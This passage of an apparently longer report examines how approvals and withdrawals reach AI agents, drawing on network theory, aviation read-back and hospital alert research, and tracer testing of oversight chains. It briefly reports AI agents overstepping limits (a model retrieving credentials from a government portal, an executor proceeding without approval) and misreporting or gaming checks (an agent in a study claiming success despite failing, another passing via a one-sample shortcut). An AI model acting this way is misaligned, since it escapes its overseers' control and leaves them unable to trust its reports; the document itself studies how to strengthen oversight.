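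A corrected judgement also has to replace the old one wherever people have copied it. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 18 September, a briefing note for ministers reported no evidence that anyone had accessed credentials. Services Australia had been reviewing its own logs, so the note may not have relied on the email alone. Ten days after the note, OpenAI published a statement that the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics.

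By then, the earlier assessment was in at least two documents and in the memory of everyone who had read them. Correcting the website would not correct the briefing note. Notifying early makes this problem more likely, since a preliminary account is more likely to need changing. Early notification is still worthwhile, but the sender should number each update, state which earlier statements it replaces and send it to everyone who received those statements.

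The same problem occurs inside a company. An approval to delete a database might exist in a ticket, a manager's email, a project summary and the working memory of two agents. If the company finds ten copies and has a 95% chance of correcting each, there is a 40% chance that at least one stays wrong. Keeping a list of who received each judgement helps. Making the deletion software check a single official record is more reliable, because an outdated copy then can't authorise the deletion, even if it misleads a reader.

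### Why neither side can be certain

Suppose the reviewer sends a withdrawal to the agent. The network may lose the message, so the reviewer asks for an *acknowledgement*, a reply confirming that the message arrived. The network may also lose the acknowledgement. The agent could ask the reviewer to acknowledge that reply, but the network could lose the reviewer's acknowledgement too.

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described this difficulty, now known as the *two-generals problem*, in *Some Constraints and Tradeoffs in the Design of Network Communications* (1975). Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. They want a procedure that guarantees they both attack or both stay put, no matter which messengers get through.

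No such procedure can ever lead to an attack. The proof assumes that neither general attacks if no message arrives, because one of them would then not know about the plan.

1. Suppose that a suitable procedure exists. Of all the ways in which it can end in an attack, take the one in which the fewest messages arrive.
2. Consider the last message to arrive, and call its sender A and its recipient B. A receives nothing after sending it.
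3. Now suppose that the enemy captures this messenger and every later one. A still receives nothing after sending the message, so A can't tell the difference and attacks as before.
4. The procedure guarantees that A never attacks alone, so B must attack too.
5. This is an attack in which one fewer message arrived, which contradicts step 1.

Adding more acknowledgements doesn't help, because the argument applies to a procedure of any finite length. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), explained the result in terms of what each side knows. When the first message arrives, B knows the plan. When the reply arrives, A knows that B knows. Each further message adds a level, but a guaranteed joint attack requires *common knowledge*, in which every level holds. They also showed that common knowledge can't be achieved even if every message arrives,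 as long as the delivery time is uncertain.

Oversight is usually easier than this because the two sides don't have to act together. An agent that receives a withdrawal can stop without knowing whether the reviewer has received its reply. If the reply arrives, the reviewer knows that the agent received the withdrawal, and neither side needs to send anything more. But no procedure can guarantee that the reviewer will ever find out.

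The problem is more serious when one party has to take over from another. Suppose a company wants to replace one agent with another on the same accounts. If the new agent starts only after the old one confirms that it has stopped, a lost confirmation leaves the accounts unattended. If the new agent starts anyway after ten minutes without a confirmation, both may make the same payments. The company can't rule out both outcomes, so it has to decide which would do less harm.

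### How much retries help

Retries can make failure rare, even if certainty is impossible. If the network loses 10% of messages and each loss is independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The reviewer is less well informed than this suggests, because replies can be lost too. The reviewer receives a reply to a given attempt only if both the message and the reply arrive, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

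| Attempts | Agent never receives the withdrawal | Reviewer receives no reply | Chance, given no reply, that the agent never received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 4% |

If three attempts to send the withdrawal get no reply, the agent has probably received it and the replies have been lost. But a 15% chance that the agent hasn't received it is still far too high when the agent is about to delete something the company needs.

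These figures depend heavily on the losses being independent. If the whole channel is also out of service 1% of the time, three attempts fail about 1.1% of the time, and five attempts fail almost as often. Three emails to the Services Australia inbox would have waited for the same sweep. Later attempts should therefore use a different route, such as a telephone call or a message to another person. The published timeline shows no second attempt by OpenAI before the signals directorate got in touch on 16 September.

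The sender also has to choose a *timeout*, the time to wait for a reply before trying again. If the agent normally replies within 5 seconds, a timeout of 10 seconds allows three attempts in half a minute. With a timeout of 2 seconds, the sender would send duplicates of messages that had already arrived, which may slow the channel further. With a timeout of an hour, the sender would retry too late to stop a deletion due in five minutes.

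Retries can also introduce errors. An agent that receives "lower the spending limit by $1,000" twice would lower it by $2,000, whereas repeating "stop deletion request 17" has no further effect. And if the approval was also sent several times, a delayed copy might arrive after the withdrawal and appear to reinstate the approval. Numbering the messages solves both problems, as long as the agent ignores duplicates and never lets a lower-numbered message override a higher-numbered one.

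### Why the confirmation has to come from the acting party

A reply is useful only if it comes from the right place. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that many functions of a network, including reliable delivery, can be completely and correctly implemented only with the help of the programs at its two ends. They described a network at MIT that checked data on each link between computers, which led programmers to assume that transmission was reliable. An intermediate computer had a fault that occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data internally, where no link check applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing their files with old printed listings.

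The same paper describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, could notify a sender that a message had reached the destination computer. It reports that these acknowledgements were of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the destination computer had acted on the message.

A receipt from the ticketing system shows only that the withdrawal reached that system. If three more handoffs remain before the agent and each succeeds 98% of the time, there is about a 6% chance that the withdrawal won't reach the agent. The reviewer needs *end-to-end confirmation*, which comes from the party that acts. That party is the software that carries out the deletion in the database case, and the people who took the portal offline in the Medicare case. An automatic reply from the mailbox would not have been enough.

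The confirmation is also more useful if it states what happened to the request. A reviewer who receives only "Message received" can't tell whether the deletion has already happened. A reviewer who receives "Request 17 blocked at 10:03, no records deleted" knows that it hasn't, and one who receives "Request 17 completed at 10:02" can at least start restoring the backup. If the recipient is a person, the sender may also want them to read the message back, a practice that researchers have studied in detail in aviation and medicine.

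Receipts from the stages in between are still useful, although they don't prove that the action has stopped. Saltzer, Reed and Clark accepted that checks within a network can improve performance by catching many errors early. Receipts also show where the message stopped if the final confirmation fails to arrive.

### Choosing a fallback when no answer comes

Eventually, an agent that is ready to act will ask whether its approval still holds and get no answer. It then needs a fallback, which should depend on the chance s that the reviewer has withdrawn the approval, the harm H of acting on a withdrawn approval, and the harm D of delaying when the approval still holds.

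If the agent acts, its expected cost is s × H, since it does harm only if the approval was withdrawn. If it waits, its expected cost is (1 − s) × D, since the delay is needless only if the approval still held. It should therefore wait if:

s × H > (1 − s) × D

This is the same as waiting whenever s is greater than D / (D + H). Some invented figures show how much the answer depends on the action:

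| Action | s | H | D | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer database | 1% | $500,000 | $200 | $5,000 | $198 | Wait |
| Send a $40 refund | 1% | $40 | $10 | $0.40 | $9.90 | Act |
| Disconnect a server during a cyberattack | 5% | $20,000 | $300,000 | $1,000 | $285,000 | Act |

For the database, waiting is better whenever the chance of a withdrawal is above 0.04%, or about one in 2,500. Nobody can estimate s that precisely, but almost any realistic figure is higher. The company needs careful estimates only when the two costs are close. It should set the fallback for each kind of action in advance, since an agent intent on finishing its task may judge H poorly.

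The lack of an answer can be evidence of a withdrawal. Suppose that reviewers withdraw 1% of approvals, and that the status service fails to answer 5% of queries normally but half of them after a withdrawal, because the incident that alarmed the reviewer has often disrupted the network too. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a withdrawal when no answer comes is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495), or about 9%, which is nine times the 1% an agent would assume if it ignored the missing answer.

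An adversary may also prevent an answer from arriving. For years, many web browsers that checked whether a website's security certificate had been revoked accepted the certificate if the checking service didn't respond. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, pointed out in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) that an attacker who could intercept a user's connection could usually block the check as well. He compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. A fallback that lets the agent proceed without an answer has the same weakness, but one that makes it stop lets an attacker halt the company's work.

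The formula also assumes that waiting eventually produces an answer. If the delay costs $200 a day and answers take a day on average, D is $200. But if the reviewer has left the company and an answer would take 100 days, D is $20,000, and an agent following the formula would delete the database. That would be foolish, because the agent could ask somebody else. A good fallback therefore specifies who to ask next and when.

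### When waiting is dangerous

In the cyberattack example, waiting is the riskier choice. The agent wants to disconnect a server before malicious software spreads from it, and the reviewer can't be reached. Even with a 50% chance of a withdrawal, acting would have an expected cost of $10,000, compared with $150,000 for waiting. A rule that agents must stop whenever they lose contact with an overseer would do a lot of harm here.

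Stopping a running system also has consequences. If an insulin pump loses its connection, shutting down could leave the patient without insulin, but continuing to follow an outdated instruction could deliver too much. A sensible fallback might be to sound an alarm and deliver a modest background dose that a doctor has set in advance. Likewise, an agent that can't confirm the approval to delete a database could make it read-only, which prevents new data from being added without destroying anything. Such intermediate actions are often better than either option in the formula because they reduce both H and D.

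Pilots can't stop and wait either. Under US rules, a pilot who loses radio contact while flying in cloud generally continues along the route in the last clearance, at an altitude the rules determine. Controllers know these rules, so they can keep other aircraft out of the way and coordinate reasonably well with the pilot without exchanging messages. An overseer who knows an agent's fallback can plan around it in the same way.

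The calculation also applies to incoming warnings. If Services Australia had thought on 11 September that an email like OpenAI's had a 10% chance of being genuine, closing the portal immediately would have been worthwhile only if leaving a real hole open did more than nine times as much harm as a needless closure. The harm from a real hole may have seemed small because the portal held no individual patient records, but closing the portal would probably have done little harm too, since researchers could have managed without it for a few days. The agency's decision to validate the warning first was therefore defensible, but it would have been much harder to defend for a system that held medical records.

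### Regular signals that an approval still holds

If the agent relies on the reviewer to tell it when an approval is withdrawn, instead of asking for confirmation, it cannot tell from silence whether the approval still holds, the withdrawal message was lost or the monitor has crashed. Services Australia received no warning about its portal for almost three months after the break-in, but this was no evidence that the portal was secure.

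The solution is to send regular signals, which engineers call *heartbeats*, while everything is in order. A monitor might send the deletion software a "still valid" message every minute, and the software would refuse to act once the messages stopped. A crash of the monitor would then stop the software just as a withdrawal would. A similar arrangement is the *lease*, a permission that expires after a short time unless the issuer renews it. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases for shared files in 1989.

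An approval that expires unless the reviewer keeps renewing it avoids part of the two-generals problem. Suppose each signal extends the approval by three minutes. A reviewer who stops the signals at 10:00 knows that no new deletion can start after 10:03, even if every message and reply after 10:00 is lost. This guarantee depends on clocks instead of message delivery. It fails if the agent's clock runs slow, or if a signal sent before 10:00 arrives late and the software counts the three minutes from its arrival. It also doesn't cover a deletion that began at 10:02 and takes an hour.

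The company has to decide how many missing signals to tolerate. If the monitor sends one signal a minute and the network loses 10% of them independently, the choices are:

| Missing signals in a row before the software stops | Longest time it can still act after the signals end | Average time before a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 18.5 hours |
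| 5 | 5 minutes | 77 days |

Stopping after one missing signal would interrupt the work constantly, and staff would soon look for ways to turn off the check. Stopping only after five makes false stops rare but lets the work continue for four more minutes without a signal. For an action that takes seconds and can't be undone, it is better to require a fresh signal immediately beforehand and accept occasional delays.

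Each "still valid" signal should also come from the process that checks for withdrawals, and include the time of the newest evidence that process has read. If a separate timer sends the signal every minute, it will keep doing so after the checking process has crashed. People can't renew an approval every minute, so software has to send the frequent signals, while the reviewer renews the underlying approval every day or week.

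A railway accident shows how such a signal can continue after the person sending it can no longer act. Many trains have a pedal that the driver must hold in position, and releasing it applies the brakes. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, lost consciousness at the controls. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs kept the pedal in place. The train sped up, left the track on a curve and overturned, killing him and six passengers. The pedal could detect pressure but not whether the driver was conscious. Some later systems also require the driver to respond to a prompt at intervals. This is harder to do by accident, though a tired driver can learn to do it without much thought.

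## Choosing a confirmation step: evidence from aviation and medicine

The pedal at Waterfall confirmed only that something was pressing on it. Replies to messages have a similar limit, because a reply proves no more than what someone had to do to produce it. Suppose a reviewer withdraws the approval for deletion request 17. Four confirmation steps are possible:

| Step | Example | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
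|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic receipt | "Delivered 10:01" | The message reached a machine | Nobody may have read it |
| Click to acknowledge | An operator presses "OK" | Someone had the message on screen | They may not have taken it in |
| Read-back | "Stop request 17 and keep the database" | The recipient has the right words | They may misunderstand them or not act on them |
| Report of the action | "Request 17 blocked at 10:03, no records deleted" | Someone or something reports that the action happened | The report may be false or concern another request |

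Aviation uses all four kinds of confirmation. Controllers and pilots can exchange text messages over a data link, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* lists the permitted replies. Systems can return a technical acknowledgement. ROGER means that the pilot has received the message, while WILCO means that the pilot understands the instruction and will comply. BACK ON ROUTE reports that the aircraft has rejoined its cleared route. Pilots can also answer UNABLE or STANDBY. An interface with only an "OK" button doesn't allow those replies, so an operator who can't stop a deletion has no way to say so.

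### The read-back loop

Most of the evidence concerns speech. By radio, the loop runs as follows:

1. The controller addresses one aircraft by its call sign and gives an instruction in standard wording.
2. The pilot repeats the instruction and adds the call sign.
3. The controller compares the repetition with the original instruction.
4. If they differ, the controller corrects the pilot, who reads the instruction back again.
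5. The pilot carries out the instruction, and the controller can often see the result on radar.

The third step is a legal duty. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* requires controllers to listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy immediately. The FAA's *General Control* likewise makes US controllers responsible for ensuring that read-backs are correct and include a call sign. It also prescribes how to say numbers, so that nine becomes "niner" and is harder to confuse with five.

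Under the British rule, pilots must always read back items such as runway clearances, altitudes, headings and speeds, but they may acknowledge some other instructions in a way that shows they have understood. A US training handout, the FAA's *VFR Pattern ATC Readbacks*, similarly tells pilots to "Read back the critical numbers. Acknowledge the rest."

Confirmation takes radio time, which is a good reason to be selective about what to confirm. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) studied ten hours of recordings. Handing aircraft from one controller to the next, including waiting for replies, occupied the frequency for about two of those hours.

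### How often the loop fails

Researchers have counted wrong read-backs on tapes from three parts of US air traffic control: towers, approach control (which handles aircraft near airports) and en route centres (which handle aircraft in between).

| Setting | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, early 1990s | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
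| Towers, 1994 | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach control, mid-1990s | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| En route, Kansas City, 2016 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Pilots made mistakes in fewer than 1% of read-backs in every setting. Controllers missed 44 of the 136 mistakes, leaving one uncorrected error for roughly every 500 instructions. A simple acknowledgement would have revealed none of the 136. Read-back is therefore much better than a click, but it depends on a listener who is often busy. A controller writing for AVweb admits that a heavy workload tempts controllers to move on before the pilot finishes reading back.

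These counts leave out misunderstandings of messages that pilots did not read back. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, found that pilots answered 27% of tower messages with only an acknowledgement such as "roger", and another 7% with only a click of the microphone. If pilots had misheard those messages as often as the ones they read back, about ten more errors would have gone unnoticed, on top of the seven that controllers missed. The real number is probably lower, because pilots tended to give only an acknowledgement when the message was short.

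The error rate also depends on what researchers count. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, counted every missing element as an error in 51 hours of recordings. About 71% of pilots' responses were faulty, but nearly all only left something out. About 4% contained a substituted or transposed element. Both kinds of error were more common in responses to longer messages, so the researchers recommended covering at most three topics in one transmission and giving route clearances separately.

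Some of the most worrying readback errors occur because pilots and controllers tend to hear what they expect. In one of Cardosi's examples, a controller told a pilot to change to runway 16 left, and the pilot read back a clearance to land on 16 right. In another, the controller assigned a heading of 135 and runway 12, and the pilot read back a heading of 120. The controller missed the error and later had to correct the aircraft's course. Readback is therefore weakest when an instruction changes an established plan, as withdrawing an approval does.

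The wrong party can also confirm a message. On one of Cardosi's tapes, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway, and one accepted a landing clearance meant for the other. A pilot can also read back a radio frequency correctly but then dial a different one. Lennertz and colleagues list misdialling among the reasons aircraft lose contact with controllers.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full read-backs in approach control rose from 60% in the 1996 analysis to more than 82% in 2004, which suggests that pilots' habits can improve. The British rule doesn't normally require a spoken read-back for text messages. As Lennertz and colleagues explain, text removes the risk of mishearing, but a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can still misread one.

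### Read-back in hospitals

Hospital laboratories telephone urgent results to wards, where a nurse or doctor writes them down. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) had laboratory staff ask the recipients of 822 such calls to repeat the message, which revealed errors in 29 calls (3.5%). This is several times the aviation rate, although the two fields count errors differently, so the comparison is loose. The rate may be higher perhaps because ward staff have no standard phrases for test results and may be busy with something else when the call comes. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether patients did better. Still, repeating a message takes only a few seconds, and the error rate makes it hard to argue against doing so.

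Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014) compared read-back with a simple reply in 88 simulated emergencies, in which nurses and assistants had facts about the patient that an arriving anaesthetist needed. Anaesthetists who read a fact back were an estimated 8.3 times more likely to know it afterwards than those who said nothing, and those who gave some other reply were an estimated 3.2 times more likely. Nobody assigned the anaesthetists to read back, so some of the difference may arise because they read back the facts that caught their attention. The result still suggests that repeating a message helps the recipient remember it, as well as letting the sender check it.

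### Restating a handoff in the receiver's own words

When hospital doctors change shifts, the outgoing doctor hands over every patient to the incoming doctor. I-PASS is a programme for organising this conversation, named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions. Unlike an exact read-back, this requires the incoming doctor to decide what matters.

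Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested the I-PASS handoff program in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They compared admissions from before and after its introduction, 10,740 in all, and actively looked for errors instead of relying on staff to report them.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
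| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

After the nine hospitals introduced I-PASS, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, with no significant change in the length of the conversation. Non-preventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had begun treating healthier patients. But the study had no randomised control group, and only six of the nine hospitals had a significant fall in errors. I-PASS also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so it is unclear how much the receiver's synthesis contributed.

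Later studies are encouraging, but their evidence on harm is weaker. In 32 hospitals, Starmer and colleagues (2023) found that the share of spoken handoffs in which the receiver gave a synthesis rose from 31% to 83%, and reported harm related to handoffs fell by 47%. The doctors who reported the harm knew about the programme. Parent, LaGrone and colleagues (2018) ran a trial in which eight intensive care units adopted a version of I-PASS in random order. Clinicians reported less often that they were poorly prepared after a handoff, but patients' length of stay and time on a ventilator did not change. Those outcomes depend on many things besides handoffs, so the trial may have missed a smaller benefit.

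### Alerts that doctors opened but did not act on

The most direct evidence on clicking to acknowledge comes from a US hospital for military veterans, where software alerted doctors to each seriously abnormal result. Singh, Thomas and colleagues studied imaging alerts in *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009) and laboratory alerts in *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results in an Electronic Medical Record* (2010). They counted an alert as acknowledged if a doctor opened it within two weeks. They then checked medical records, and contacted doctors where necessary, to find out whether anyone had followed up within about a month, for example by ordering another test.

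| | Imaging | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,196 | 1,163 |
| Never acknowledged | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| No timely follow-up, among acknowledged alerts | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| No timely follow-up, among unacknowledged alerts | 9.7% | 10.1% |

Doctors acted on acknowledged alerts slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant in either study. When the two studies are combined, follow-up was missed for 6.8% of acknowledged alerts and 9.8% of unacknowledged ones, a difference of borderline significance. Acknowledgement may help a little, but it was poor evidence that a case was safe, because about four in five missed follow-ups came after a doctor had opened the alert.

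Unacknowledged alerts did nearly as well as acknowledged ones, partly because doctors had other ways to learn of a result. When a radiologist also spoke to the doctor about an image, the odds of a missed follow-up were 88% lower. When the software alerted two people instead of one, the odds of a missed follow-up roughly doubled. Each person may have assumed the other would deal with it, much as the programmers in Srinivasan and colleagues' AI teams left the final test to someone else.

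The volume of alerts is another likely cause. In a survey of 2,590 primary care practitioners in the same national health system, Singh, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2013) found that the typical respondent reported 63 alerts a day. About 70% said they received more than they could manage, and 30% said that care had been delayed because they missed a result. In another system, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

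### Asking for more than a click

Designers can make an alert harder to dismiss. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. One group got an alert that almost completely blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, which can cause dangerous bleeding. These clinicians dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A strong barrier also stops justified exceptions unless someone can lift it quickly.

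Another approach is to ask for a judgement. TREWS, a machine-learning system that monitors hospital patients for sepsis, asks clinicians to evaluate the patient and then confirm or dismiss the alert. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals, all of whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This looks much better than the results for opened test alerts, but it doesn't prove that confirming saved lives. Staff may have confirmed sooner on well-run wards or in clearer cases, and the adjustment can't remove every such difference.

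Evidence on AI-written handoffs is less advanced. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a hospital ward. Doctors rated these notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' notes 4.50. The study did not track patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the gap matters or whether a receiver's questions would have closed it.

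### What carries over to AI oversight

Controllers in the Kansas City recordings issued an instruction about every 31 seconds. Read-back is still practical at that pace because the messages are short and predictable, the vocabulary is fixed, and the sender is listening when the reply arrives. A reviewer of AI agents often sends a paragraph of conditions about an unfamiliar task and may be asleep when the agent answers. Pilots are also themselves in danger if they misunderstand, whereas an operator with a deadline may lose nothing by ignoring an instruction to stop.

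Read-back is also weaker evidence from a language model than from a person. A pilot who misheard an altitude will usually repeat the wrong one, so a correct repetition suggests that the pilot heard correctly. A model can copy "do not delete the customer database" perfectly because the sentence is in its input, and then delete the database anyway. Similarly, the executor correctly acknowledged that an approval was missing but still asked to send the vendor summary.

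A copy from the agent still shows whether the earlier handoffs changed the message. If a summariser has turned an instruction to stop into a suggestion, the agent's copy will contain the suggestion. If the message has fixed fields, software can compare the copy with the reviewer's original field by field and alert someone only if they differ. Unlike a busy controller, it won't miss a third of the discrepancies.

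The reviewer can test the agent's understanding by asking a question whose answer isn't stated in the message. If the agent has been told to stop until finance has opened the backup, the reviewer might ask, "Finance has found the backup file. May you delete the database now?" A wrong answer reveals the misunderstanding before it does damage, but a right answer is less informative because the agent may reason differently in the middle of a long task. For people, the synthesis step in I-PASS, in which the receiver restates the handoff, serves the same purpose. The sender should check the restatement, and it should not replace the original record. Otherwise, it becomes another summary that may omit a condition.

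Two aviation rules apply almost unchanged. Under the data-link procedures, a controller who overrides an open clearance should do so by voice, restate the whole clearance if it had several parts, and cancel the old message only after the pilot has acknowledged the new instruction. A reviewer who changes one condition of an approval should likewise send the complete new approval and keep the matter open until the recipient confirms it. Prinzo and colleagues' advice about message length also applies, because if one message stops one deletion, permits another and changes a deadline, the recipient could get any of the three wrong when confirming it.

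For an irreversible action, only a report of the action is strong enough, and it should not come from the agent alone, since the agent in *CURA* usually claimed success even when it had failed. The suitable step depends on what the message is for:

| Message | Confirmation to ask for | Who or what should provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine notice that needs no action | Automatic receipt | The messaging system |
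| Conditional approval for a human operator | Restatement of the condition and the planned action | The operator on duty, by name |
| New constraint for an AI agent | Exact copy of the fields, plus a test question for serious cases | The agent, with software comparing the copy |
| Withdrawal of approval for an irreversible action | Report that the action is blocked and has not happened | The software that carries out the action |
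| Warning to another organisation | Name of the person dealing with it, then a report of what they did | That person |

Requiring the strongest confirmation every time would recreate the overload the doctors described. A click is enough when a mistake would do little harm, and software can handle most receipts and comparisons without showing them to anyone.

Software can also look for missing actions without asking anyone to confirm. Murphy, Wu and colleagues (2015) used it to search the records of 10,673 patients with findings that might indicate cancer, and it flagged 1,256 who seemed to have had no follow-up. In a randomised trial, reviewers checked the flagged records and contacted the doctors of patients in one group. By the end, 73% of those patients had received a diagnostic evaluation, compared with 52% in the control group. For the customer database, an equivalent program would check,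 a minute after each withdrawal, whether the deletion request is still active, and telephone the duty officer if it is.

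## Testing the chain and judging whether it works

Monitoring for missed withdrawals can detect a failure only when a reviewer withdraws something, which may happen rarely. If reviewers withdraw one approval a month, the company will need five years to observe 60 withdrawals. It can get similar evidence much sooner from a *tracer test*, in which a tester enters a known judgement at the start of the chain, changes it midway and records what reaches the acting party.

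### Running a tracer test

Suppose the company wants to know whether a withdrawal would stop its agent from deleting a customer database. One trial could run as follows:

1. The tester creates a dummy database that resembles a real one but contains nothing anyone needs, and requests its deletion through the usual channel.
2. The tester writes an answer sheet with every field that should reach the agent, and keeps it from everyone else in the chain.
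3. A reviewer who knows about the test files an ordinary approval, for example "delete once finance has opened the backup".
4. At a random time before the agent acts, the reviewer withdraws the approval in the place where reviewers normally do so, and notes the time.
5. The tester saves the exact text that reaches the agent and the deletion software, with arrival times, and records what each of them does.
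6. The tester compares this text with the answer sheet. If something is missing or late, the tester works back through the stages to find out where it went wrong.
7. The tester tells the staff, removes the dummy database and cancels any leftover approvals.

Some trials should leave the approval in force, because otherwise a chain that blocks every deletion would get a perfect score. In other trials, the tester could change the facts instead of the judgement, for example by logging in to the dummy database without telling the reviewer. These trials also show whether anyone notices the change and reports it.

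The planted message should be about as clear as a real one. Passi and Singh (2026) describe a similar problem in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. At a computational biology laboratory they observed, scientists testing AI agents on routine analyses disagreed about how much of the method to include in the instructions, and their supervisor worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the task. Similarly, a test using a carefully drafted withdrawal would reveal little about how the chain handles a busy reviewer's hasty paragraph. The company could reuse the wording of past withdrawals instead.

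### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Delivery rate | Changes that reached the acting party before a set deadline, divided by all changes sent |
| Time to confirmation | Time from the change to end-to-end confirmation |
| Fields retained | Required fields that reached the acting party with their meaning intact, divided by all required fields |
| Actions on expired approvals | Actions taken after the approval had expired or the reviewer had withdrawn it, divided by all approved actions |
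| Overrides | Stop orders that someone overruled, divided by all stop orders received, with separate counts for those with and without a recorded reason |

Each measure can mislead. If nine withdrawals are confirmed within two minutes and a tenth is never confirmed, the average confirmation time is at most two minutes and leaves out the only failure. A better report gives the median and the number still unconfirmed at the deadline. Similarly, a record that loses only its stop status keeps seven of its eight fields, or 88%, so the company should report the stop status separately.

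The rate at which an agent acts on expired approvals depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 approved actions, 10 of them on expired approvals, and 12 approvals in total expired before use. The rate is 1% of all its actions, but 83% of the cases where it should have refused to act.

Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar that also produced Gaube and colleagues' framework. The seminar's evaluation group proposed measuring overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. Its example measures for interventions included time to resolution and adherence to protocols. None of the group's examples measures whether a judgement arrived intact or was still current. Time to resolution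 includes delivery delays, such as time waiting in an inbox, but doesn't separate them from time spent on careful thought.

The seminar's legal group added that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. Testing cannot determine the threshold, since a delivery rate of 98% may be good enough for small refunds but far too low for irreversible deletions. The participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

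### How many trials a claim needs

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 60 trials, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty successes in a row are therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
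|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Less than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Less than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Less than 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A few successful tests are weak evidence that the chain works. A chain that loses one withdrawal in 20 would still pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time.

The strictest version of the test also rejects good chains. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the claimed limit of 1%, 299 trials will still produce at least one failure 78% of the time. The company should therefore decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to accept. If it keeps testing until the figures look good, the 95% confidence no longer applies. If it repairs the chain after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different chain.

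The trials also have to be independent, but trials in the same shift share a duty officer and a network, so their results can be correlated. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per shift and ρ is the correlation between their results. With six shifts of ten trials and a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials count as only about 21 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 5% to about 13%.

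A company could complete 299 trials in a year by running about six a week. Software can test the automated handoffs thousands of times overnight. Trials of the whole chain are still needed because small failure rates add up over several handoffs, and two programs that work well separately may still misread each other's messages.

### Why a good outcome is weak evidence

If reviewers need to withdraw 2% of approvals and the chain loses every withdrawal, the other 98% of actions still turn out well, and there is a 36% chance that 50 actions in a row will do no harm. Similarly, some summaries in the handoff experiments deactivated blockers without leading to any forbidden actions.

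Passi and Singh found an example in the laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong result.

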